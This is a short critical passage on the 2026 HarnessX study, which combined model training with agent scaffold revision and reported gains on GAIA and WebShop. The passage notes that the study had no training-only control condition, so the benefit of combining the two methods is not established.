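*HarnessX* (2026) tests a related claim, that alternating between model training and scaffold revision beats revising the scaffold alone. Adding training raised the best success rate from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop. However, the experiment had no condition that trained the model and left the scaffold alone. If training alone had also added about five points, combining the two would have no benefit beyond the sum of their separate gains.
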